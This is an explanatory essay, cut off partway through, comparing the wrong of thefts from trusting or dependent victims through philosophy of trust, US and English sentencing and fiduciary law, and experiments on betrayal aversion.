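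Ruth was frail and lonely before Frida came, but she still ran her own life. By the end she depends on Frida for almost everything, including her beliefs about what has happened in her own house. When Frida remarks that Ruth trusted her, Ruth thinks she probably never trusted Frida, "But then she didn't trust herself."

Mackenzie explains this kind of damage using the philosopher Karen Jones's view that trust and distrust are emotional attitudes that affect what people notice. Someone who trusts a carer tends to overlook evidence of dishonesty, while someone who distrusts the carer may see it everywhere, so both attitudes tend to confirm themselves. Repeated betrayal could therefore distort a person's judgement in opposite ways. She might start to treat honest helpers as thieves or, like Ruth, lose confidence in her own perceptions and rely more on the person deceiving her.

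In a later book, quoted in Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Baier says the worst pathology of trust is "a life-poisoning reaction to any betrayal of trust." Such a reaction is worse for someone who needs care. If the employer in case D became suspicious of everybody, he could do his own accounts, but a frail woman who did the same would still need someone to help her wash and eat.

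A novel can show how such damage might happen, but not how often. Distrust is also not always a sign of damage. Mackenzie's other example is Aminata, the heroine of Lawrence Hill's *The Book of Negroes*, who has escaped from slavery and has good reason to distrust white people. She comes to trust a white couple who employ her, and they abduct her three-year-old daughter. Her earlier distrust was justified, but she often had to leave what she valued with people who might betray her.

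### Using weakness as the means

A thief who steals from a weak person exploits her only if he uses her weakness to do it. Suppose the online thief in case A buys ten thousand stolen passwords, and the frail woman's happens to be among them. Her frailty plays no part in the theft, and he may never learn of it. Now suppose he instead pretends to be from the bank and phones people whose first names were popular eighty years ago, because he expects them to be alone and easily confused. If he takes the same $20,000 from her this way, he has also exploited her.

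Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds compare two accounts of what is wrong with exploitation. Goodin thinks the wrong lies in taking unfair advantage of someone. The opportunity to do this is greatest when one person has discretionary control over something that another needs and cannot get elsewhere, as the carer does in case C. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks the wrong lies in using another person's weakness for one's own gain and in the humiliation this involves. On his account, being vulnerable means being open to use by others, rather than to harm.

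Wood's account fits thefts with equal losses better, because on this account the wrong lies in how the thief got the money. It also answers Panitch and Horne's objection in the four thefts, since the woman's weakness is part of what the thief did to her and not merely a risk she already faced.

This argument also helps with a puzzle about O'Neil's account, which seems to imply that a carer does less wrong if she lets her client see in advance that she is a thief. The warning may prevent a betrayal of trust. But if she then takes the cash in front of a client who cannot replace her, her openness makes the abuse of power worse, because she is relying entirely on the client's helplessness and adding the humiliation of having to watch.

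Exploitation does not require a relationship, so it cannot by itself explain why a carer's theft from a vulnerable woman is worse than a phone scammer's. Both take advantage of her weakness, but only the carer had agreed to look after her.

### Whether trust and dependence add up

People who judge case B the worst may think that trust and dependence each make a theft worse by a fixed amount, so a theft involving both is worse than a theft involving only one. Or they may think the two interact, so that betraying someone's trust matters more when she is also dependent.

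The four thefts cannot distinguish these views, because none of the victims is a healthy person who deals with the thief but distrusts him. Case D can supply one with a small change. Suppose that the employer thinks his bookkeeper dishonest but keeps him on because he is cheap, and call this case D*. If each letter stands for how serious the theft is, trust and dependence simply add together when

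(B − C) − (D − D*) = 0.

Suppose someone scores the thefts out of ten and gives case B nine, case C seven, case D six and case D* four. Trust then adds two points whether or not the victim is dependent. If she gave case D five instead, trust would add two points for the dependent client but only one for the healthy employer, so trust and dependence would interact. The comparison is still rough because the thieves have different jobs.

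Trust and dependence interact. Ruth accepts Frida because she needs help, and Frida uses her position to make Ruth need more of it. Trust also leads people to drop precautions, and a frail woman has fewer to begin with. But these effects mainly make thefts easier and larger, and the comparison holds the loss constant.

When the losses are equal, it is less clear that the wrongs interact. O'Neil's idea that trust is an honour suggests that dependence might reduce what trust adds to the wrong. A woman who cannot bear to doubt her only carer may honour that carer less than an employer honours the bookkeeper he judged the most honest of ten he interviewed. But the employer could have chosen not to trust anyone, while the woman had little choice but to depend on someone. A carer who abuses her trust exploits something she could hardly have withheld.

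On the simplest view, the woman in case B has two complaints besides the theft. She trusted the carer, and the carer knew she could not manage without help. The employer in case D has only the first complaint and the client in case C only the second, so case B would be worse than either even if the two complaints did not strengthen each other. But a thief like Frida, who wins someone's confidence and uses it to make that person more dependent, does something worse than committing the two wrongs separately, because she weakens her victim in order to rob her.

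### Protection without taking over

Even if duties to protect people grow with their dependence, it is a mistake to conclude that frail people should lose control of their own affairs. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds think Goodin's account invites this mistake because it concentrates on protection and pays too little attention to autonomy. In her own chapter of *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie gives the example of Australia's Northern Territory National Emergency Response Act of 2007, which used the vulnerability of children in remote Indigenous communities to justify coercive state intervention. The same thing can happen within a family. After the theft in case B, a daughter might take over her mother's bank account, cancel her card and forbid her to hire anyone else. This would protect the mother from carers but leave her wholly dependent on her daughter.

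But condemning the carer more harshly for robbing a dependent person does not give the daughter or anyone else permission to run the client's life. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds would also say that the daughter's well-meant intervention could create pathogenic vulnerability. They argue that protection should promote people's autonomy wherever possible, and several contributors to their book understand autonomy as an ability that people develop and use with support from others. On that view, the daughter would do better to have the bank send statements in large print and to let her mother choose someone to read them with her.

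Baier adds that people can fail those who trust them by doing more than they were asked to. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. She means well, but she is untrustworthy as a babysitter. A carer who secretly moved her client's savings into a better account would make the same mistake, even if the client earned more interest. According to Piper, Baier later suggested that arrangements that depend on trust should give the more vulnerable party more power and include somewhere to take grievances. Both measures protect people without making their decisions for them.

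Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds accept that nothing may remedy a person's powerlessness in some cases of incapacitating illness. A woman with advanced dementia, for example, needs somebody else to look after her bank account. The objection is harder to answer for people who can manage their money on some days and not on others. Under Goodin's principle, others owe them more as they become more dependent, but the principle does not specify who should decide how dependent they are, and the person best placed to judge is often the carer.

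## Philosophical argument: whether all wrongdoing is a breach of trust

O'Neil assumes that the carer in case B had a duty not to steal before her client trusted her. A more ambitious theory would explain that duty by trust as well, so that even the online theft in case A would be a breach of trust of some kind. The Danish theologian and philosopher Knud Ejler Løgstrup (1905–1981) came close to such a theory in *The Ethical Demand* (1956), thirty years before Baier's essay. The philosopher Colin McGinn has proposed a simpler one.

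### Løgstrup's ethical demand

Løgstrup wanted to explain in "strictly human terms" what there is in human life that makes sense of the commandment to love one's neighbour. His answer was that people are in each other's power far more than they notice. Suppose that a woman asks a stranger for directions. Løgstrup's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People cannot deal with one another without exposing themselves. The woman trusts the stranger a little simply by speaking to him, and he might respond coldly.
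2. Her exposure gives him some power over her. He can help her, send her the wrong way or make her feel foolish for asking.
3. He has to use this power either for her good or for his own.
4. He is not entitled to put himself first, because his life and everything good in it came to him as a gift.
5. He therefore ought to use his power for her good.

Løgstrup calls this the ethical demand. It is unspoken, and it concerns what would be best for the woman, which may differ from what she asks for. It is also one-sided, since the stranger has no right to expect anything in return.

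The argument fails without the claim that life is a gift, even though that claim looks like a religious extra. McMullin, in *Trust in the World*, points out that having someone in your power might just as easily prompt you to take advantage of them as to help them. Frida saw how much Ruth depended on her and took Ruth's money. Løgstrup answers that people who think of their own lives as a gift stop worrying about what they are owed, and can then respond to another person's weakness by helping.

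The third step is doubtful. A shopkeeper who sells a customer a decent kettle at the usual price serves both her interests and his own, and that doesn't seem wrong. Løgstrup leaves most such exchanges to law, convention and everyday morality, which he distinguishes from the ethical demand. He thinks these norms give people rights against one another, but that nobody has a right to insist that others act wholly for their sake.

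This makes his theory less useful for explaining the four thefts than it first appears. The woman in case B has a right to keep her $20,000, but on Løgstrup's view that right comes from social norms. The ethical demand requires much more of the carer, but the woman has no standing to make that demand herself. The ethical demand therefore cannot explain her complaint "I trusted you", which she makes on her own behalf.

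In *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, a review of two books of writings by and about Løgstrup, Darwall thinks Løgstrup was wrong to deny that people have any basic claims on each other. One can act for another person's sake by doing what she asks, even while thinking she would be better off without it, as when someone lights a friend's cigarette. Løgstrup warns against taking over other people's lives, but according to Darwall, only because it is often bad for them. A carer who overrules a client for the client's own good may have wronged her even if she ends up better off.

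### McGinn's basic rule

In *An Ethics of Trust*, McGinn asks what is common to familiar duties, such as not to steal, lie, break promises, commit adultery or turn up late. He suggests that the basic rule is "Be trustworthy!", and he uses a dictionary definition of trustworthy people as those whom others can rely on to be honest, truthful and reliable. Before proposing this rule, he considers the idea that each violation breaks an implicit promise. But it is a stretch to say that a thief has promised not to steal, and the idea would not explain the duty to keep promises.

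Lying and promise-breaking fit this rule easily, because liars are not truthful and people who break promises are not reliable. Stealing is harder to fit to the rule. McGinn's clearest example is stealing from friends who have let you into their house. He regards shoplifting as an intermediate case, since shops trust their customers to some extent but also employ guards. A starving person who takes fruit from an orchard because society has treated him unfairly may hardly be guilty at all.

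This ranking is hard to believe when applied to case A. The online thief gets into the account by defeating the bank's security, so the woman and her bank trust him even less than a shop trusts its customers. If theft were wrong only as a violation of trust, it would be less clear that stealing from her is wrong than that shoplifting is.

McGinn could reply that his rule is about being trustworthy, and a thief can be untrustworthy even if nobody trusts him. That would cover case A, as well as case C, where the carer is untrustworthy although her client has no trust to betray. But the rule then explains little. If being trustworthy includes being honest, and being honest includes not stealing, the rule already contains the duty it was supposed to explain. It also no longer supports the claim that all wrongdoing is a breach of trust, because a person can be untrustworthy without breaching anyone's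 trust.

McGinn does not think that his rule covers all of morality. Someone who hits a stranger over the head with a brick is wicked, he says, but has not been untrustworthy. He concludes that morality has two basic values, trust and harm. On this view, the carer in case B both breaches trust and causes harm, while the online thief mainly causes harm. That is a reasonable account of why betrayal is worse, but it means that betrayal is an additional wrong and that trust does not explain every wrong.

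### People who expected nothing better

McGinn rejects the suggestion that everybody trusts everybody else not to attack them, which would make the attack with the brick a breach of trust. The victim may have distrusted the attacker all along, and the attacker may have given him no reason to do otherwise, yet the attack is still wrong.

The problem is worse when the wrongdoer has destroyed the trust himself. A slave whose owner beats her every week soon stops expecting anything better. If the beatings were wrong because they breached her trust, the owner could make them less wrong by being consistently cruel. O'Neil can still condemn a theft from someone who has stopped trusting the thief, but someone who thinks every wrong is a breach of trust cannot.

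A defender might say that the slave was entitled to expect better, even though she did not. That is true, but she was entitled to it because her owner had no right to beat her. The beating was therefore wrong because of what he owed her, whether or not she trusted him.

Cruelty to animals raises a similar difficulty. Some animals probably trust people. Baier writes of the ability of "human and animal creatures" to give or withhold trust, in a passage quoted in *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from a journal of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America. A man who calls his dog over and kicks it might therefore be betraying it. But a fox in a trap has never trusted anyone, and torturing it for fun would be just as wrong.

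The fox is in the man's power, so Løgstrup's emphasis on power could explain the wrong, but that explanation would not need trust. This would bring his theory close to Goodin's argument from dependence. Løgstrup's later books also treat mercy, like trust, as one of the basic ways people respond to others. He describes mercy as an impulse to free another person from suffering. It could easily extend to a fox, but it does not require the fox to trust anyone.

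### Loyalty among criminals

In some groups, keeping trust is wrong. Kirton mentions omertà, the Mafia's code of silence, and similar codes in religious cults. Members who go to the police may feel they are doing wrong, although Kirton thinks breaking the code can be objectively right. Suppose a gang member has sworn to keep the gang's secrets and then learns that the others plan to kill a witness. If "Be trustworthy!" were the basic rule of morality, it would be hard to see why he should warn her.

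McGinn can answer that preventing the murder matters more, since harm is his other basic value. This seems right, but it weakens his reason for keeping harm off the list of duties. He says a rule against causing harm would have too many exceptions, because surgeons, boxers and soldiers all cause harm, often with justification. But a rule against breaking trust has exceptions too, since informers, undercover police officers and people who lie to murderers are often justified in breaking it.

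The gang case is simpler on O'Neil's account. The member had no obligation to help conceal a murder, so the gang's trust had no obligation to reinforce. He may owe them other things, such as not lying about what they did, and they may still feel betrayed. But trusting him to keep quiet cannot give him a duty to let the witness die.

Baier did not think trustworthiness was always a virtue. She wrote that immorality "thrives on some forms of trust", and according to ELCA's essay, she thought both trust and trustworthiness had "deplorable" forms. Judging which forms are deplorable requires some standard besides trust. Darwall reports that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related point about Løgstrup, that trust may be natural, especially in children, but mature trust has to survive rational criticism.

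### Why trust cannot be the source of every obligation

O'Neil's idea that betrayal violates a second-order obligation suggests a more general objection, which would apply even if a cleverer theory could accommodate the counterexamples. The woman in case B trusts the carer to respect the obligation not to steal. If that obligation came from the woman's trust, she would be expecting the carer to respect an obligation that existed only because she expected it. If it came from some earlier trust, the same question would arise about the obligation that trust concerned. At least one obligation must therefore come from something other than trust.

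The same essay from the Lutheran journal quotes Robert Benne, a critic of a church statement on sexuality. Benne argues that people come to trust those who act well, so trust is a response to moral behaviour and cannot be the principle behind it. He is right that the carer should have been honest whether or not her client trusted her. But he goes too far if he means that trust never adds a duty, since the carer's knowledge that her client trusts her seems to affect what she owes.

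Someone who defines trust as relying on another person's goodwill can avoid the circle, because a person can rely on goodwill without thinking she is owed it. But they still have to explain why people owe goodwill to whoever relies on it. Andy relied on Sara to feed his mice out of affection, but this gave him no right to her affection.

Løgstrup's belief that life is a gift has the same problem. In *The Ethical Demand*, God gives life and demands that people respond in the same loving spirit. Darwall doubts that God's demands could oblige anyone unless people already owed God gratitude, or God already had authority over them for some other reason. McMullin suggests a secular alternative, in which the demand's authority comes from the good itself. This avoids the question about God, but then the obligation comes from what is good for people rather than from their trust.

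### Trust that comes before any act of trusting

The best reply is that the objection concerns only particular acts of trust, such as a client's trust in her carer. Løgstrup wrote that "trust is basic" and that distrust is only its absence. If some general trust comes before all promises and relationships, perhaps ordinary duties depend on it, and the online thief violates it even though his victim never trusted him in particular.

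Stern (2017), in *'Trust is Basic'*, distinguishes four things that Løgstrup might have meant:

- Children begin by trusting people and learn to distrust them later.
- Practices such as conversation would be impossible if people were not mostly honest, so trust is the reasonable default.
- Trust is good and distrust is a lack of it, much as illness is a lack of health.
- People did not invent trust, as they invented the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because human life could not function properly without it.

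Stern thinks the third and fourth ideas together fit Løgstrup best. The first two are more familiar, but neither shows that all wrongdoing is a breach of trust.

Stern describes a young child on her first long car journey who asks her parents, "Are we nearly there yet?" It may not occur to her that they could give a false answer. Stern uses the example to suggest that children may begin with a mere absence of distrust, from which trust and distrust both develop. Adults, too, may need only ordinary confidence that things will go as expected to get through the day. But a person can have that confidence about a bus timetable. If general trust is no more than this, the theory that all wrongdoing is a breach of trust can cover every wrong only by giving up the difference between trust and reliance.

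The argument from conversation is stronger, since a lie works only if people generally expect the truth. Løgstrup illustrated how natural it is to speak openly with an example based on his wife's questioning by a Nazi officer who was looking for him. A woman in that position knows that anything she says may put someone in danger, yet she has to keep stopping herself from talking frankly. The example is persuasive about how people speak, but nobody would think she wronged the officer by deceiving him. A society can also survive many liars. To show that a particular lie is wrong, the argument would need something like a principle of fairness, which forbids people to exploit honesty they do not practise themselves.

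Stern illustrates why trust is good with the bishop in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who takes in the ex-convict Jean Valjean and lets him sleep within reach of the household silver. Everyone else sees a dangerous criminal, but the bishop sees a man who could change. For Løgstrup, this openness to other people is part of what makes trust valuable, and a society without it would be damaged even if it kept going. This view is attractive, but Valjean already had a duty not to steal the silver before the bishop trusted him.

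McMullin interprets Løgstrup's general trust as a background confidence that the world is broadly safe and good, which makes it easier for people to trust strangers and help them without asking for anything in return. She acknowledges the worry that such optimism may seem a cruel joke to people who have suffered terribly. It would also be odd for all of morality to depend on this confidence, because someone who thinks the world is hostile has the same duty as anyone else not to rob people.

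Some people also lose this confidence. McMullin discusses Jean Améry, whom the Nazis tortured, and Susan Brison, who has written about sexual assault. Both describe how violence can destroy a person's trust in the world. If a second attacker assaulted someone who had lost that trust, he would wrong her no less than the first did. A defender could reply that the trust belongs to human life in general, not to any particular victim. But then the attacker would be violating something she no longer had, and it would be hard to explain why the wrong was done to her.

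Améry's and Brison's accounts show, however, that people can lose their trust in others because of someone they never trusted. After the online theft, the woman in case A might stop answering the phone and refuse to let a new nurse into the house. She would have suffered some of the damage people associate with betrayal, although the thief had not betrayed anyone.

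## Law: how breach of trust and a victim's vulnerability raise the penalty

Judges, unlike philosophers, have to decide how much worse it is to rob a trusting client than a stranger, because they must pass sentence. Sentencing rules and court decisions therefore record what lawmakers and judges concluded after dealing with many real cases. This record is an imperfect guide to how serious the wrong is, because lawmakers can have other reasons for raising a penalty. But it is unusually precise, especially in the US federal courts, where judges start from a points system.

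### Two separate increases

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) gives each offence a base offence level and lists adjustments for the victim and the offender's role in a separate chapter. Judges add up the levels and look up the matching sentencing range in months in a table. The ranges have been advisory since 2005, but judges must still calculate them.

Under section 3B1.3, judges add two levels if the defendant abused "a position of public or private trust" in a way that significantly helped to commit or conceal the offence (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill*, 2013). Under section 3A1.1, they add two levels if the defendant knew or should have known that a victim was vulnerable (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Hate Crime Motivation or Vulnerable Victim*, 2007). An appeal court opinion on FindLaw quotes the definition of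 a vulnerable victim, which covers anyone unusually vulnerable because of age or physical or mental condition, or otherwise "particularly susceptible to the criminal conduct".

The victim's opinion of the thief does not matter under either rule. A position of trust is a job with professional or managerial discretion, meaning the holder makes important decisions with little supervision. The official commentary includes a lawyer acting as someone's guardian but excludes an ordinary bank teller or hotel clerk, however much customers trust them. Lexplug's case summary *United States v. Reccko* describes an appeal court that refused to apply the increase to a police receptionist because the job lacked this discretion. Both rules therefore give the same result in cases B and C, although only the woman in case B trusts her carer.

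Vulnerability has a narrower meaning than frailty. In a fraud case that FindLaw also publishes, the defendant argued that living in a nursing home did not by itself make someone a vulnerable victim. The opinion quotes an earlier ruling that the test is the individual victim's ability to avoid the crime. By that test, the woman in case A is not a vulnerable victim if the thief happened to buy her password, but she probably is if he chose her for a phone scam because of her age.

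### The sentence for each theft

Suppose that each thief moves the $20,000 electronically, pleads guilty to wire fraud, and is in the lowest category of criminal history. Wire fraud has a base level of 7. Leaving other adjustments aside for now, the rules in force in October 2026 add four levels for a loss of more than $15,000, making 11. Unless Congress intervenes, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) will raise the thresholds on 1 November 2026, and a loss of exactly $20,000 will then add only two levels, making 9. The Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) explains that, because of inflation, the same sum now reflects less harm and less culpability than it used to.

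| Theft | Increases | Range before 1 November 2026 | Range from 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen password, thief unaware of her frailty | None | 8–14 months | 4–10 months |
| A: phone scam aimed at old people | Vulnerable victim | 12–18 months | 8–14 months |
| B and C: carer with little discretion | Vulnerable victim | 12–18 months | 8–14 months |
| B and C: carer who manages the client's money | Both | 18–24 months | 12–18 months |
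| D: bookkeeper | Position of trust | 12–18 months | 8–14 months |

The bookkeeper probably holds a position of trust if nobody checks his work. In *United States v. Roberts* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the increase for an employee who defrauded her employer by entering false records of payments. The carer's case is harder because it depends on her duties. If her job is to cook, do the washing and post the cheques her client signs, she resembles the bank teller and faces the same sentencing range as a phone scammer who never met the client. If she decides which bills to pay and signs the cheques herself, a judge could reasonably find that she held a position of trust.

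Comparing levels with sums of money gives a rough idea of how much these increases matter. Under the new rules, a carer with both increases is at level 13, the same level as a stranger who takes between $55,000 and $150,000 from a healthy adult. But breach of trust alone raises the level no more than taking $20,001 instead of $20,000 would.

The two increases do not interact. From November, the bottom of the range is four months with neither increase, eight with one and twelve with both. Under the older figures, the second increase adds more months than the first, but only because each level adds more months higher up the table, whatever the crime.

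For first offenders, a victim's vulnerability can raise the penalty more than a breach of trust does. Judges can take two levels off for someone with no criminal history points if the crime caused no substantial financial hardship and other conditions are met. The vulnerable-victim increase rules out this reduction, but the position-of-trust increase does not. If the bookkeeper qualifies, his range from November falls to 4–10 months, while the range for the carer who manages her client's money stays at 12–18.

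Judges could depart from these ranges if they thought the increases too small. In an older report on elderly victims of fraud, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that courts apparently considered the vulnerable-victim increase adequate, at about 25 percent by its estimate. It also warned that case files often left out the victim's age. Judges seldom use either increase. The Commission's *Chapter Three Adjustments* shows that of 61,239 people sentenced in fiscal 2025, 1,077 received the increase for abusing trust and 494 received the increase for a vulnerable victim. These figures are a poor measure of how seriously judges regard such conduct, because federal courts deal mostly with drugs, immigration and firearms.

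### Whose trust the thief abused

Federal courts disagree about whether the defendant must have abused the victim's own trust. Lexplug's *United States v. Guidry Case Brief* describes a tax fraud case in which the Tenth Circuit cancelled the sentence increase because it required the position of trust to be connected to the victim. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found no such requirement in the rule's wording. On that interpretation, the rule would punish the misuse of a position regardless of who was hurt, so a bank manager who used his position to launder a stranger's money could receive the increase without betraying the stranger.

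The increase also covers people who only pretend to hold a position of trust, because such people "generally are viewed as more culpable", according to the commentary reproduced in Justia's *Role in the Offense* (2005). In *United States v. Brewer*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2025) upheld the increase for a man who posed as a wealthy, experienced investor and spent his victims' money. Frida, who told Ruth that the government had sent her, might qualify too, since she took over the banking.

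### Carers in England and Wales

The Sentencing Council's general guideline for judges in England and Wales applies more easily to ordinary carers. It treats abuse of trust as an aggravating factor when the offender had a significant responsibility towards the victim that the victim was entitled to rely on, and it gives carers, paid or unpaid, as an example. The client in case C was entitled to rely on her carer's honesty, even though she did not expect the carer to be honest.

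Judges sentencing theft choose among three bands of culpability. An offender belongs in the top band if he breached a high degree of trust or deliberately targeted a victim for her vulnerability, and in the middle band if he breached some lesser degree of trust. For property worth between £10,000 and £100,000, which includes the $20,000 here, the starting point is two years in prison in the top band and one year in the middle band. An offender who both breached a high degree of trust and targeted a vulnerable victim still starts at two years, though the judge can go up to three and a half.

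Judges consider the victim's fear and loss of confidence separately, as part of the harm. They can therefore count them in case A without treating the theft as a betrayal. Under the general guideline, offenders are also more culpable if they made the victim vulnerable, for instance by isolating her, as Frida did to Ruth.

### When the relationship makes the crime

Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a position of trust can turn otherwise lawful conduct into a crime. The age of consent in England and Wales is 16, but a teacher who has sex with a willing 17-year-old pupil at his school commits an offence and can go to prison for up to five years. A similar rule forbids care workers from sexual activity with people with mental disorders in their care, with a maximum sentence of 14 years for the most serious acts. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the disorder prevented the person from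 refusing.

The prosecutor also does not have to prove that the pupil trusted the teacher. These offences fit Goodin's concern with dependence better than O'Neil's account of trust. The teacher has so much influence over the pupil's life that Parliament did not want courts to decide, case by case, how freely the pupil agreed. But a list of forbidden relationships is a crude guide to wrongdoing. Parliament added sports coaches and religious leaders only in 2022, and a coach who slept with a 17-year-old athlete in 2021 abused his position just as badly.

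### Fiduciary duty and gains that cost nobody anything

Civil courts impose the strictest duties of loyalty on fiduciaries, such as trustees, company directors, solicitors and people who hold a power of attorney. Justice Bertha Wilson described three usual features of such relationships in her dissent in the Canadian case *Frame v Smith* (1987), and later judges often followed it. The fiduciary has some discretion or power, can use it alone to affect another person's interests, and that person is particularly at the fiduciary's mercy.

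The difficulty with Goodin's principle was that a thief with a stolen password has much the same power over a bank account as someone entrusted with it. Courts have mostly avoided this problem by also requiring an undertaking. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Galambos v Perez* (2009) that nobody becomes a fiduciary merely because someone else is vulnerable to them. They must have undertaken, at least implicitly, to act in the vulnerable person's interests. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court decided that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers were not fiduciaries. The customers may have trusted the dealers to find them a good loan, but the dealers were plainly selling cars on their own account and had never promised loyalty. Lawyers who want to make technology companies fiduciaries would face the same obstacle.

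A fiduciary must avoid conflicts between her duty and her own interests, and must not profit from her position without the informed consent of the person she serves. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new one for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and the profits. He reasoned that if trustees could keep leases that landlords had refused to renew for beneficiaries, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

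The same rule would apply to a carer with a power of attorney who put her client's $20,000 into shares for a month, made $3,000 and returned only the original sum. The client has lost nothing but can still claim the $3,000. This seems to strongly support the idea that disloyalty is a wrong even when it does no damage.

The support is weaker than it looks, because the rule applies to honest people too. In *Boardman v Phipps* (House of Lords, 1966), a solicitor and a member of the family he advised used information from their work for a trust to buy shares in a company and turn it round. They acted in good faith and made the trust a great deal of money. They still had to give up their own profit, though the court allowed them generous pay for their work. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court refused to relax the rule for fiduciaries who could show they would have made the same profit without any breach.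 Judges defend this strictness mainly as a way to remove temptation, since a client can rarely find out what her fiduciary was thinking and it is simpler to take the profit away.

### Undue influence

Some victims hand over the money themselves. Ruth signed a very large cheque for Frida, and Frida could have called it a gift. The doctrine of undue influence allows a court to cancel such a transaction if the other party's influence kept the giver from deciding freely.

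Undue influence in a private house is difficult to prove, so courts will sometimes presume it. Under the leading English case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the giver must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person over her affairs, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. Giving a carer half her savings would call for one, unlike giving a box of chocolates. The carer must then produce evidence that the giver decided freely, for example after advice from an independent solicitor. In some relationships, including those of solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and young child, the law assumes that one party has influence over the other.

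Undue influence is closer to the philosophers' idea of trust than the sentencing rules are, because the giver's actual opinion of the other person can matter. But it does not require trust. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls said that it also covers the exploitation of vulnerable people, and that no single word, whether trust, dependence or domination, fits every case. A distrustful client who signs a cheque because her carer threatens to leave could therefore get her money back.

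A court can set aside a gift for undue influence without finding that anyone behaved badly. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who joined a religious sisterhood gave it nearly all her property. The judges did not accuse the mother superior of dishonesty, but they thought the gift could have been set aside if the woman had not waited years after leaving to complain. The doctrine protects people's freedom to decide what to do with their property, so it gives only indirect evidence about how wrong it is to betray them.

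### Why a higher penalty does not prove a greater wrong

A carer can alter receipts and intercept the post, so she is harder to catch than a stranger. Lawmakers who cared only about deterrence would therefore punish her more severely. Suppose the police catch half of all thieves who are strangers to their victims, and each one caught goes to prison for eight months. A stranger then faces an expected penalty of 0.5 × 8 = 4 months. If the police catch only a third of dishonest carers, the sentence for a carer must be twelve months to give the same expected penalty. These figures are invented, but with them deterrence alone would justify a bigger increase in the sentence than many actual increases, without assuming that betrayal is wrong.

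The federal guidelines are consistent with this explanation. LSU Law's *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* quotes the commentary's example of a position helping an offender, which is that it might make the offence harder to detect. The same section of the guidelines also adds two levels for using a special skill, so a chemist who uses his training to make illegal drugs gets the same increase as a guardian who robs her ward, though he may have betrayed nobody.

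Deterrence does not fully explain these increases. The commentary calls people who abuse trust more culpable, and judges can apply the vulnerable-victim increase only if the offender knew or should have known about the vulnerability. A rule meant only to protect weak people would have less need for that condition. The most reasonable conclusion is that lawmakers think theft is worse when it abuses trust or targets a vulnerable victim, and also want to discourage both kinds. We cannot tell from the size of an increase how much is due to each reason.

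Not every legislature sets a higher penalty for carers. Section 368 of California's Penal Code creates separate offences for caretakers who steal from elderly people and for others who do so, but sets the same maximum penalties for both. Prosecutors must prove that someone who isn't a caretaker knew, or had reason to know, that the victim was elderly. They don't have to prove this for a caretaker, so the carer in case B is easier to convict than the online thief in case A.

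The law gives more support to treating trust and vulnerability as separate factors than to any view about how much each matters. It gives little support to O'Neil's claim that the victim's own trust makes a difference, since most of these rules apply equally in cases B and C. But lawmakers may have left the victim's trust out for a practical reason. If it affected the sentence, a dishonest carer's lawyer would have a reason to question a frail woman about how suspicious she had always been.

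## Controlled experiments: how people react to betrayal and to equal harm without it

Lawmakers may punish a dishonest carer more heavily because they think she has done something worse, or because she is harder to catch. Experiments can help separate these reasons, because a researcher can keep the harm the same and change only who or what causes it. In some studies, people say how severely they would punish an act or which of two products they would buy. In others, they decide whether to risk real money on a stranger.

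Researchers in both areas write about betrayal aversion. In its narrow sense, this means being less willing to take a risk when a loss would come from another party breaking one's trust than when it would come from chance. For example, a woman shows betrayal aversion if she would stake $10 on a lottery with a 60 percent chance of winning but would not hand $10 to a stranger from a group in which 60 percent of people are honest, even though she could win or lose the same amounts. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) uses a broader definition, which also includes a greater willingness to punish people who break trust.

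### Punishing people who had a duty to protect

Much of this research began with a 2003 paper by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who asked people to judge the same bad act by offenders with and without a duty to protect others. According to Aimone and colleagues, participants judged treason by a military officer to be a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor. People also tend to want harsher punishment when the offender's job was to prevent the harm, as when a day care worker abuses a child.

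These judgements agree with most of the sentencing rules but are probably based less on deterrence. Sunstein (2025) reports in *The Outrage Heuristic* that in certain personal injury cases, people's outrage closely predicts how much they want to punish. They care about deterrence but do not try to work out which punishment would deter best. If people judge betrayal the same way, they punish the day care worker more, mainly because she makes them angrier rather than because she is hard to catch.

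The comparison between the officer and the conductor has two weaknesses. Officers usually know more secrets, so participants may have assumed that the officer's treason did more damage. An officer also has a duty to protect his country whether or not its citizens trust him, just as the carer in case C has a duty to a client who distrusts her. The result therefore suggests that people condemn offenders more for violating a duty to protect, but it cannot show whether the victim's own trust increases that condemnation.

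*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) also mentions the 2003 paper's finding that people punished intentional betrayals more than accidental failures with the same consequences. This is weaker evidence about betrayal, because people usually blame others more for intentional harm, whether or not it involves betrayal.

### Airbags that can kill

Koehler and Gershoff also tested whether people would accept more danger to avoid a betrayal. Participants chose between two cars that were identical except for their airbags. With one airbag, the driver had a 2 percent chance of dying in a serious crash. With the other, the chance was 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the force of the airbag opening would kill someone who would otherwise have survived. In 10,000 serious crashes, about 200 people would die in the first car and about 101 in the second, one of them killed by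 the airbag.

Most people chose the first car. When the researchers replaced the airbag risk with an equal risk of another kind, most chose the safer car, so people were not simply confused by an extra percentage.

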